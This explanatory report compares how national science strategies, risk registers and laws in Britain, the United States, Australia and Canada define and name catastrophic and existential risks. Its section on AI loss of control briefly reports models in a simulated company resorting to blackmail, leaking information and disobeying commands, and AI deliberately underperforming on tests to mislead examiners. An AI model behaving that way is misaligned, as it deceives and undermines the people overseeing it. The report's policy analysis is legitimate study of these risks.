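# How national science and innovation strategies treat catastrophic and existential risks

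## The government documents that name grave risks

A science and innovation strategy is a government document that sets the aims and priorities of publicly supported research and innovation across fields. Many governments publish one, usually through the science ministry, and many use it to explain why taxpayers should pay for research. Much of the explanation is economic, based on growth, jobs and competitive industries. Ministers also often mention dangers such as pandemics and climate change, because research produces vaccines, flood forecasts and cleaner energy. They sometimes call these dangers "societal challenges", meaning broad public problems that they want research to address.

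A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could set back human civilisation worldwide. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or, on wider definitions, permanently destroy its prospects. Nuclear war and severe pandemics are familiar examples of grave risks, and advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, is a newer one. Governments can name such risks in science strategies, risk registers, AI strategies and security or resilience strategies. Different officials write these documents for different readers, so anyone checking whether a government has noticed a danger has to read across all of them.

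### What a science and innovation strategy steers

Governments use national science and innovation strategies to set out what science and technology should contribute to social and economic development, according to the OECD's overview *National strategies, agendas and plans*. The strategies also set priorities for public investment and identify areas for reform, such as the funding of public research. In a 2025 survey of countries' science policies by the European Commission and the OECD, national plans and strategies were the second most common kind of governance measure, after international arrangements.

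National science and innovation strategies are also political documents. *Towards a new vision of innovation through COVID-19* examined 171 strategy documents from 11 countries, released between 2013 and 2021. Depending on the context, governments wanted to build consensus, manage the organisations involved, signal where policy was heading, or serve an internal purpose of the issuing body. This makes a mention of a danger hard to interpret. A pandemic may appear in a strategy because someone intends to fund work on it, or because it helps to defend a budget.

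The United Kingdom is an example of this steering. In March 2023 its Conservative government launched the Science and Technology Framework, led by the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister described the framework as the "strategic anchor" for policy, and it came with an immediate £250 million for technology missions in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology (designing biological systems with engineering methods). In DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2024), the minister in charge described an approach meant to last until 2030.

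The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the framework and reissued it the following April. The UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025) contains ten "levers", which range from skills and procurement to regulation. One lever is funding. The government had just announced a record £20.4 billion for research and development, and it wanted that spending to support its "national missions", a set of broad domestic goals, and the eight growth sectors of its industrial strategy. Another lever is a list of critical technologies, which a government singles out for support because of their economic or security importance. The UK's five are AI, engineering biology, quantum technologies, semiconductors and advanced connectivity. When the government first chose them in 2023, its criteria included "threats and resilience" as well as market potential and national security,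 so danger played some part in the choice.

The list matters because funders follow it. *Tomorrow's technologies*, from the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), repeats the same five technologies and describes UKRI as a national asset for delivering the framework. UKRI also has its own strategy for 2026 to 2031. In *One year of leading UKRI*, its chief executive, Chapman (2026), describes the aim as "matching the money to the mission", meaning that future spending has to advance knowledge, improve lives or drive growth. Priorities therefore pass from the government's framework to UKRI's strategy and then to grants. A danger that ministers mention only in a foreword has a much less obvious route to research money than one tied to a technology or a mission.

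How long a strategy lasts depends partly on politics. The framework was supposed to run to 2030, but a new government rewrote it after two years, and on 22 July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that had led it. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities*, Salmon (2026) reports on a conference speech the new science minister gave to university leaders that September. McDonald said that Burnham wanted "to put science in the service of industry", and that defence, reindustrialisation and public services all had great scope for research. McDonald also expected ministers to give clearer direction on research priorities as UKRI moved away from grant competitions in part of its portfolio. Apart from defence, none of those headline priorities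 concerns disasters, though a speech is much weaker evidence than the text of a strategy.

### The risk register, the AI strategy and the resilience strategy

A national risk register is a published list of the serious emergencies a government plans for, usually scored by likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, is responsible for the UK's. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each risk, officials take a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its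 likelihood and impact from one to five. They assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and malicious acts over the next two, because malicious threats change faster.

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuing problems that gradually wear down a country's economy, security or way of life. The UK government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 of them under seven themes, and counts climate change and the evolving impact of AI as chronic. At every update of the register, each risk owner (the department or agency responsible for assessing and planning for a risk) has to show how chronic risks make acute events worse.

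A national AI strategy sets out how a country will develop and adopt AI and, to a varying degree, keep it safe. The nearest British equivalent is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, an independent report that DSIT commissioned and whose recommendations the government answered one by one. The plan is mainly about capturing the benefits of AI. But as a House of Lords Library briefing notes, it also recommends continuing to support and expand the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the government agreed. An AI strategy can therefore include safety work even when the general science strategy contains nothing on it.

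DSIT ran both science policy and AI policy from 2023 until the summer of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) then moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and created an AI taskforce close to the prime minister. If the new science department's next strategy contains little about the dangers of AI, one reason may be that the subject is now another department's responsibility. The separation is incomplete, since the Cabinet Office and the science department jointly issued the AI minister's speech on AI and national safety in October 2026.

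Security and resilience strategies set out what the state will do. A security strategy deals mainly with hostile states, terrorists and other deliberate threats, while a resilience strategy covers how a country withstands and recovers from shocks of any origin. In a June 2026 debate, a minister called domestic resilience "a fundamental element of our national security strategy" and pointed to the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). In that plan, the Cabinet Office (2025) committed to keep assessing the country's resilience so as to direct resources where they are needed, and to help the whole of society prepare. Much of this work applies whatever the cause of an emergency, since a hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a saboteur has cut the power.

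| Type of document | Purpose | UK example | Department responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and innovation strategy | Set priorities for public research and innovation | Science and Technology Framework (2023, reissued 2025) | DSIT; since July 2026, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| National risk register | Describe and score emergencies for planners | National Risk Register (2026) | Cabinet Office |
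| National AI strategy | Guide the development, adoption and safety of AI | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | DSIT; since July 2026, Cabinet Office |
| Security or resilience strategy | Set out how the state will prevent, withstand and recover from threats | Resilience Action Plan (2025) | Cabinet Office |

### The dangers in question

Lists of global catastrophic risks mostly overlap but differ on some entries. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge gives national policymakers a short list: tipping points in the climate or in nature, harmful uses of AI, advanced biotechnology, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It mostly covers risks that people create, which probably explains why it leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes.

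In its 2026 register, the UK government puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5 to 25% over five years. It gives this risk the highest impact score, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. The pathogen could be natural or engineered.

Nuclear war could start deliberately, by miscalculation or by accident. Besides the blast and radiation, smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which publishes reports on catastrophic risks, says arms control is weakening and cites Russia's suspension of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

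Climate change causes most of its damage gradually, through heat, floods and strain on food and water supplies. Concern about catastrophe focuses on tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet sustains itself.

An asteroid a kilometre or more across could throw up enough dust to damage agriculture worldwide. Such impacts are extremely rare, and astronomers can look for these asteroids in advance.

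A supervolcano is a volcano that can eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in one eruption. The sulphur from such an eruption could cool the planet for years, and nobody knows how to prevent one. The most recent happened in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago.

Unlike all of these, advanced AI has no past catastrophe to serve as a model. People worry about two quite different things, misuse and loss of control.

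### AI misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system works as that person wishes. Cyberattacks are the clearest present case, since AI can automate parts of an attack, speed it up and let less skilled people attempt it. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That attack was not catastrophic, but the fear is that AI could give similar help to someone who wants to disable a power grid or make a dangerous virus.

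Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human oversight and regaining control is hard or impossible. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The House of Lords Library, following an international scientific report that some 30 countries commissioned, describes passive and active routes to it.

On the passive route, people gradually stop supervising AI systems, and each step can look sensible at the time. An organisation hands decisions to an AI system because it is quick and usually right. The decisions become too fast or too complex for staff to check, staff trust the output more than they should, and organisations that automate further put pressure on their competitors to follow.

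On the active route, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it. Either someone designed it to resist control, or it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended, for instance because its developers specified its goal badly. In one experiment the Library cites, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a simulated company and put them under stress; the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. A system might also deliberately underperform on a test so that its examiners underestimate its abilities.

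The Library's briefing for a debate in January 2026 states that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but differed on when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. That assessment is almost a year old, and ministers have since grown more alarmed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke in October of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and of the need for machines that leave human beings in charge. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham urges countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Straits Times reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

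A government whose official text warns of AI-assisted cyberattacks has addressed misuse but may not have considered loss of control. Even CSER's phrase, "malicious or accidentally harmful use", describes loss of control rather poorly, because nobody is using a system that has evaded its overseers.

### What it means for a danger to be missing

A danger can be absent from one document, from all of them, or only from the public ones.

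A risk may be missing from one government document only because another covers it. If a science strategy omits pandemics but the risk register ranks them near the top, the government is clearly aware of them. It is unclear, though, whether the people who allocate research money have acted on what the emergency planners know.

A risk's absence from every government document is more serious than its absence from one, since it suggests that no department has taken on the problem, but it is also harder to establish. The British government analyses chronic risks separately from the emergencies listed in its risk register, so a reader who searched only that list could wrongly conclude that officials had never assessed climate change or AI as problems in their own right.

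The hardest risks for an outsider to judge are those that a government has assessed but left out of its public documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* points out that the British register is the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. In his foreword to the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, the then deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, wrote that officials had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 guide contains a similar warning that some highly sensitive areas are "not published or individually listed". Its examples of conflict include a conventional attack on the British mainland and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, but no nuclear strike on Britain. That omission is much more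 likely to be due to secrecy than to officials overlooking the possibility.

The same explanation could account for any other gap in a public register, and outsiders cannot rule it out. It is less convincing for a science and innovation strategy, because ministers publish one to change what universities, companies and funders do, and a priority those readers cannot see will not influence them.

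## What governments mean by catastrophic and existential

Officials sometimes leave a danger off their lists because it does not fit the category they are using. Definitions of "catastrophic" and "existential" vary widely. A "catastrophic" event can mean a thousand deaths in one country or many millions across the world, and an "existential" one can mean human extinction or slow economic growth, so an "existential" risk is not necessarily more severe than a "catastrophic" one. Whether advanced AI counts as either depends heavily on the definition.

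### The scholarly definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first widely used definition of existential risk in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal for its victims, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The world wars and the 1918 influenza do not qualify because humanity recovered from them.

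Bostrom revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which refers to premature extinction and to the loss of potential for "desirable future development". The paper describes four outcomes, in which humanity goes extinct, stagnates for ever, reaches an advanced state that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reaches a good one and then ruins it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord uses "potential" to mean all the futures still open to us. We could lose those futures through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. The dystopia could be one that hardly anyone wants, but that people cannot coordinate well enough to change.

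Both authors group these outcomes together because each threatens everything that later generations might have done. A war that killed billions would not meet the definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a world in which nobody died early might meet it if it were bad enough and permanent. Anyone applying such a broad definition has to decide which futures are worth having and predict permanence, which nobody can observe in advance. A civil servant scoring risks for a minister might reasonably find both tasks impossible.

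"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set no exact threshold but gave rough bounds. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify, while one that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would, even if some part of the world escaped it.

### Four terms in one American law

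The United States defines both catastrophic and existential risk in law. The definitions are in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence bill and which appears in the U.S. Code under *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act requires a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* notes that both parties supported it.

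Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is much narrower than the scholars' definition, which also includes permanent collapse, stagnation and inescapable tyranny, even if some people survive. One practical advantage of the narrower definition is that people can use it without agreeing on what a good future would look like.

The same Act defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events or incidents that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no threshold in deaths or dollars, so officials have to judge what counts as significant.

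The Act also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", much more loosely. According to the U.S. Code, such a threat need only be capable of causing "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilisation. American law elsewhere defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so the collapse of the American power grid could qualify even if the rest of the world were unharmed. Earlier Senate wording was stricter. It required significant harm to civilisation "at the global scale", the destruction of civilisation, or human extinction, and did not mention infrastructure. The enacted definition omits extinction, although the term still includes the word "existential".

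Congress's examples of the combined term include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, impacts from space, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Congress did not name AI, but the category of emerging technologies is broad enough to cover it. Because accidents count, the threat does not have to come from a malicious user.

The fourth term, "catastrophic incident", covers still smaller disasters, those that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", whether or not they have a lasting national impact. A hurricane on the scale of Katrina would qualify. The same American statute therefore uses "catastrophic" for both the devastation of a region and a setback to the whole of civilisation.

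### A thousand deaths in Britain

The British register's top impact category is also called "catastrophic", and it is closer to the hurricane than to the fall of civilisation. The UK government's guide to the 2026 edition describes the category only in words, as risks that would kill or injure many people and do great economic damage. The UK government printed figures for each step in the 2025 edition:

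| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions of pounds |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |

The scale has probably not changed since 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a "moderate" cyberattack in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the 2025 table. The scale apparently did not change in the previous revision either, because ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* gives the death toll and cost for "catastrophic" in an earlier edition, and both match the 2025 table.

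These figures are example indicators, and an event does not have to pass all of them. Officials score each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions (human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international effects), then combine the scores into one. In 2026 the UK government raised a failure of the water supply to a 5, or "catastrophic", after further analysis showed much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. The risks already at the top level in the 2025 edition were a pandemic, a failure of the national electricity grid, a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a civil nuclear accident in Britain, and a release of radiation from a nuclear site overseas.

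Bostrom and Ćirković regarded 10 million deaths as clearly a global catastrophe and 10,000 as too few. The category starts at only 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,100 people and a plague that killed half a million could receive the same score.

The British scale is reasonable for a register meant to help hospitals, councils and companies prepare, because a top category that began at 10 million deaths, about a seventh of the UK's population, would be almost empty. But the register's use of the word "catastrophic" is not evidence that officials have thought about the end of civilisation.

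The UK government says the register covers risks that may directly affect the UK and its interests. Under the 2025 method, officials score mainly domestic impacts, even when the event happens abroad. One of the seven dimensions covers international effects, but these are matters such as Britain's diplomatic relations, international law and migration, so deaths in other countries carry little weight unless they have consequences for Britain.

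### Canada's list, and its caveats

Canada has no statutory definition like the American one, but Policy Horizons Canada has published a broad definition. It is the federal government's foresight centre, which studies possible futures to help departments plan. Its short paper *Global existential risks* (May 2023) opens by defining existential risks as human-made or natural phenomena that could "destroy all human life or permanently limit humanity's development".

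A page later, the paper defines the risks more narrowly, as things that could destroy all human life, and adds that "some" people also include damage to civilisation beyond repair. The two passages differ in the same way as Ord's definition and the US Congress's, and the paper does not resolve the difference. In a footnote citing Bostrom and Ord, it concedes that the line between catastrophic and existential risks is clearer in theory than in practice.

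Policy Horizons Canada also states that there is no standard list of these risks. It gives the ones that have attracted most attention:

- asteroids, comets and other near-Earth objects
- supervolcanoes
- unstoppable pandemics
- cosmic events such as gamma-ray bursts
- large-scale nuclear war
- uncontrolled or misaligned AI
- bioterrorists acting alone

It adds that some lists now include runaway climate change and "global polycrisis", in which stresses in several systems, such as food, trade and migration, reach tipping points together and cause more disruption than they would separately. Other candidates, including hostile aliens, self-replicating nanotechnology and physics experiments that create black holes, now get less attention or never got much.

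This list names AI, specifically the loss of control over it, which goes further than the American Act. But the paper reports a debate without taking a position. It traces much of the concern to longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as those alive now, so a distant threat to a very large future population can require action today. Critics reply that, apart from nuclear war, the familiar existential risks are too improbable or remote to deserve much money, and that governments should address inequality and the climate change already under way. Others worry that neglecting present problems would weaken the institutions needed in a future emergency. The paper also warns against all-or-nothing thinking, since a government can give some attention to extreme risks without treating them all as equally urgent.

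The paper also suggested that recent controversies around prominent figures and donors might reduce the influence and funding of people who work on existential risk. A disclaimer states that the content does not necessarily represent the views of the Government of Canada. The paper is good evidence that federal officials could have read about misaligned AI in 2023, but weak evidence that any department took responsibility for the risk.

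### Existential for a nation, or for an economy

Politicians and officials use "existential" far more loosely than any of these definitions allow. The Biden administration's *National Security Strategy* of October 2022 called climate change "potentially existential for all nations", two months before Biden signed the Act that reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. A nation can cease to exist while its people survive, as might happen if the inhabitants of a low-lying island state had to leave.

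A case further from extinction comes from European innovation policy. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the request of the European Commission. He warned that if Europe did not become more productive, it would have to give up some of its ambitions in technology, climate policy and social welfare, and he called this "an existential challenge". The danger he described is to Europe's way of life and its place in the world, and it need not involve deaths or permanent loss.

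This usage is legitimate and older than the technical one, but it makes word searches unreliable. A search for "existential" in government documents would find Draghi's discussion of productivity and miss the British entry for a pandemic that makes half the population ill. It is safer to compare the harm each document describes: how many people and countries it would affect, and whether anyone could recover.

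### Four test cases

Four imagined disasters show how far apart the definitions are.

The first is a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, and the disease killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about two hundred times the threshold for the top British category. COVID-19 would count as a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, and very probably under the American wording. It was not existential as Bostrom, Ord or Congress define the term, because societies recovered. Policy Horizons Canada lists only "unstoppable" pandemics.

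The second is a nuclear war far from Britain that darkens the sky and ruins harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, most of them through hunger. That would be a global catastrophe by any definition. It would be existential by the scholars' definition only if the survivors could never rebuild, which Ord thought unlikely, and by Congress's definition only if no one survived.

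More surprisingly, the 2025 edition of the British register gave a nuclear strike between other countries a score of 4, one step below a failure of the electricity grid. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* attributes such a strike to one state wrongly believing that another is about to attack. The officials' scenario may have been much smaller than the war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and a famine that reached British shops could well push the score to 5. Even so, because the register emphasises domestic harm, a very large number of deaths abroad would not be enough on its own for a score of 5.

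In the third case the climate warms by four degrees over a century, with repeated crop failures and mass migration, but organised societies survive. The scholars would again ask whether the damage was permanent. The American Act is hard to apply to slow warming because its definition of global catastrophic risk concerns "events or incidents", and the example Congress gave is of "sudden" changes to the climate. Slow warming could still qualify through the famines and floods it causes. The British register gives climate change no impact score because officials class it as chronic. Policy Horizons Canada reports that not everyone regards climate change as existential while it is not yet "runaway", by which the paper means temperatures rising much faster than expected, leaving too little time to adapt.

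The last case is the passive route to loss of control, taken to its extreme. Over some decades, ministries, companies, courts and armies hand so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer take them back, even though no one has died and basic services keep running.

Losing control to AI systems could be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord, and a fairly typical one, because it resembles Bostrom's irreparably flawed future and Ord's dystopia that people cannot coordinate to escape. But they would not count it automatically. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines, and Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents that we create. If the AI systems governed well, and people or their successors flourished, the loss of control might not destroy any potential. People who think self-government is itself part of a good future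 would disagree, and neither definition settles whether they are right.

| Definition | COVID-scale pandemic | Distant nuclear war with famine | Severe climate change | Gradual transfer of decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) | No | Only if recovery is impossible | Only if recovery is impossible | Yes, if permanent and bad enough |
| Existential risk (US Act) | No | Only if nobody survives | Only if nobody survives | No |
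| Global catastrophic risk (US Act) | Very probably | Yes | Probably, through the disasters it causes | Doubtful |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats (US Act) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Impact score 5 (UK register) | Yes | Depends on harm to Britain; a related scenario scored 4 | No score, because chronic | No score, because chronic |
| Existential risk (Canadian foresight paper) | No | On the list if large-scale | Disputed | Yes on the wide wording, no on the narrow one |

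Two official definitions, one American and one British, leave out the case in which people permanently lose control of their civilisation to AI but survive. The American definition of existential risk counts only extinction. The British register scores the impact of discrete emergencies, and this case does not involve one. None of the register's seven impact dimensions measures whether people still govern themselves, so the scale would miss the loss if services improved and the economy grew.

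It is harder to say whether the wider American terms cover a gradual but permanent loss of human control. Such a loss might well "set back" civilisation, but a transfer of control through thousands of sensible decisions is not much like an event or an incident. The combined term fits better because it refers to threats from emerging technologies and does not require a sudden event. An official would still have to argue that a society with working infrastructure and no casualties had suffered significant harm.

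In each case, the danger is hard to fit within the definition because it is slow and bloodless, not because it involves AI. An AI system that helped someone release a lethal virus, or that shut down the power grid while resisting its operators, could meet the British threshold within days. An AI system that killed everyone would meet even the strictest American definition.

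## Which dangers the science and innovation strategies name

Australia's current science priorities, Britain's Science and Technology Framework and the latest White House memorandum on research priorities do not contain the words "catastrophic" or "existential". Officials use both words so loosely that their absence means little by itself. The dangers each government describes and the research it promises in response are more informative, and the three governments differ a great deal on both.

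Australia's text is *Australia's National Science and Research Priorities* (2024), in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets priorities for the next decade. Britain's is the April 2025 edition of the framework, in which the UK government describes its ten policy levers. The American text is *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a memorandum of 21 July 2026 in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, tell federal agencies which research to favour in their budget requests for the 2028 fiscal year. Budget guidance is narrower than a ten-year strategy, but this memorandum covers every field of science in a federal research budget of about $200 billion a year.

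| Text | Date | "Catastrophic" or "existential" | Dangers named | Research promised against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, National Science and Research Priorities | August 2024 | Neither | Climate change, including tipping points; pandemics; biosecurity threats; natural disasters; cyber threats; foreign interference and disinformation; shocks from geopolitical tension and rapid technological change | Anticipating pandemics; predicting and detecting biosecurity threats and disasters; future climate; resilient food, water and infrastructure |
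| UK, Science and Technology Framework | April 2025 | Neither | The impact of climate change; "natural or malicious threats" | None tied to a particular danger |
| US, research and development priorities for 2028 | July 2026 | Neither | None of this kind; the stated worry is foreign competition | None tied to a particular danger |

Counting looser terms changes the result only slightly. The Australian text contains "shocks", "extreme events" and "natural disasters". The British text contains "threats" once but never "risk". Kratsios and Vought use "risk" only for research that may fail and money that may be lost.

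### Australia's pandemics, disasters and tipping points

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources groups its priorities under five headings: net zero emissions, healthy communities, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander knowledge, the environment, and a secure and resilient nation. Under each, it lists outcomes for the next ten years and "critical research" for the next five to ten.

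The health list includes research on anticipating and responding to future pandemics. The environment list includes tipping points, extreme events and rising seas. Under the security heading, the department wants research on predicting, detecting and responding to biosecurity threats and natural disasters, and on designing buildings and infrastructure for a changed climate. It also wants the country to be ready for shocks from geopolitical tension, competition for resources and rapid changes in technology.

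These are real commitments to study grave dangers, and "anticipating" a pandemic means starting work before it arrives. But the text doesn't specify how severe a pandemic or disaster researchers should prepare for, and where it does indicate severity, it points to the middle of the range. It calls for research on food, water and infrastructure to suit "likely" future climate conditions, and it lists even tipping points under past and likely future climate. A reservoir designed for the likely climate may be quite different from one designed for the worst plausible drought. British emergency planners use reasonable worst-case scenarios, which are closer to the second approach.

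"Biosecurity" is also a broad term. In Australia it covers crop pests and livestock diseases as well as human infections, and the term appears twice in the priorities, once in an outcome about secure food and water. Research on engineered viruses would fit under biosecurity or pandemics, but the department does not mention such viruses. It does not mention nuclear war, asteroids or volcanoes either, although "natural disasters" could include an eruption and "geopolitical tensions" could end in a war.

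The priorities come with no funding. The department expects them to help guide public investment, but says they are not the only guide.

### One sentence in Britain

The British framework refers to dangers only in its introduction, where the UK government lists things that science and technology affect. The list includes clean energy, the impact of climate change, safer streets, resilience against natural or malicious threats, migration, and children's education. Ministers used it to show that science matters to every department. The framework does not specify the threats.

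The rest of the document covers the ten levers. These are policy tools, such as skills and procurement, which a government can describe without naming the dangers they might be used against. The lever on international work refers to "global challenges", but the example that follows is a programme called AI for Development. The lever on infrastructure mentions disease in connection with £127.6 million for UK Biobank, a store of health data and samples, but doesn't link this medical research to epidemics.

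The framework's chapter on regulation is about cutting red tape, though a reader might most expect to find the dangers of technology itself discussed there. A new Regulatory Innovation Office is to help companies bring products to market "quickly and safely", starting with engineering biology, space, AI and drones. Engineering biology could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but the framework treats it as a growth area and a route to personalised medicine.

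In July 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the British business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, launched a national innovation strategy in the House of Commons. In *2021 Statement on the UK's Innovation Strategy*, Kwarteng (2021) called innovation central to tackling the world's largest challenges, "from climate change to global pandemics". These dangers helped to make the case for innovation, but the "primary objective" of the UK government's *UK Innovation Strategy* (2021) is to increase private investment across the country.

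A speech in Parliament and a list of policy levers are different kinds of text, so comparing them gives little evidence that British ministers stopped thinking about pandemics once the emergency had passed. The government had also changed. In *What has changed in the new Science and Technology Framework?*, Edmund Derby (2025), a policy officer at the Campaign for Science and Engineering, compared the 2025 framework with the Conservative original of 2023 and described the new version as "same structure, different purpose". The Conservatives had chosen their five critical technologies partly with threats in mind, whereas Labour's edition introduces the same five in terms of prosperity, security and global leadership.

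### The American memorandum

Kratsios and Vought worry that the United States may lose its lead. They write that foreign competitors are racing to challenge American science, that major breakthroughs have slowed, and that other countries manufacture what Americans discover. They propose more basic research, especially in the physical sciences and engineering, and six national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors.

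The memorandum is an annex to a much longer report to the president, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). In the report's summary, the danger Kratsios has in mind is excessive caution. He complains that American regulators are good at weighing the risks of action but "blind to the costs of inaction". He wants them to weigh benefits alongside risks and to let companies try out new technologies under controlled conditions.

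Kratsios and Vought favour some research that bears on grave dangers, though they do not make the connection. They ask for work on space weather because satellites operate in it, but a severe solar storm could also bring down electricity grids. They want post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes that a future quantum computer could not break, and list it as a branch of mathematics. They include microbiology among the biological sciences that support biotechnology and medicine. A scientist who studies pandemics could probably find a priority to apply under, but would have to present the work as something other than pandemic research.

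This is odd, because Kratsios and Vought's argument for public funding applies very well to catastrophes. They want the government to support research "where payoffs are long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". Few companies can make money by protecting people against something that may not happen for a century. The memorandum also requires any agency that plans a large expansion of later-stage development to explain why the work would not happen without federal money. An agency could easily explain this for a vaccine against a virus that is not yet spreading, because the vaccine has no customers.

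Kratsios and Vought also ask agencies to draw up "gap maps", which compare the research an agency funds with the unsolved problems in its field, and then to target the most important and neglected gaps. An official could use such a map to argue for research on extreme volcanic eruptions, for example, but nothing in the memorandum suggests this.

The memorandum does not stop existing work on disasters. Agencies should support the national missions in ways consistent with their legal duties, so an agency responsible for preparing for epidemics keeps that responsibility. The omission probably matters more when agencies compete for new money, since a proposal on pandemic preparedness, unlike one on quantum materials, cannot cite a presidential priority.

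### What makes a problem a societal challenge

Australia's science priorities are "challenge-based", in the department's phrase, and many other governments organise research in a similar way. The same danger, such as a pandemic, can be both a societal challenge and a risk. The British risk register gives a probability and a worst-case scenario for a new pandemic. Australia's science priorities have a single line on pandemics, without a probability, a worst case, or a threshold for which outbreaks count.

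The two documents help with different decisions. To decide how many hospital beds to hold in reserve, someone needs an estimate of how many people could fall ill at once, but a minister deciding whether to encourage virology needs to show only that infectious disease matters and that research could help.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources applied similar tests. It chose matters "important to Australians" and looked for unique contributions Australia could make to world research. It also wanted the priorities to be based on evidence, which it listed as community input, expert advice, and the government's existing priorities. The expert advice could have included an estimate of likelihood, but the method did not require one.

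Some of the challenges in these strategies are not dangers. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe strategic plan 2025–2027* (2024) guides the last three years of the EU's largest research programme so far. The long-term global challenges it lists are climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution, the digital transformation, health threats and an ageing population. The population is ageing largely because people are living longer, and the Commission wants the digital transformation to happen. Both raise hard questions for research, but neither would belong on a list of emergencies.

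*Impact 2030* (2022), the strategy from Ireland's Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science, also mixes trouble with promise. In the foreword, the minister, Simon Harris, acknowledges the pandemic and growing pressures from abroad, then adds that "with every challenge comes an opportunity". That is fair to say of cutting emissions, which can create industries as well as costs, but it would be strange to say of an asteroid impact.

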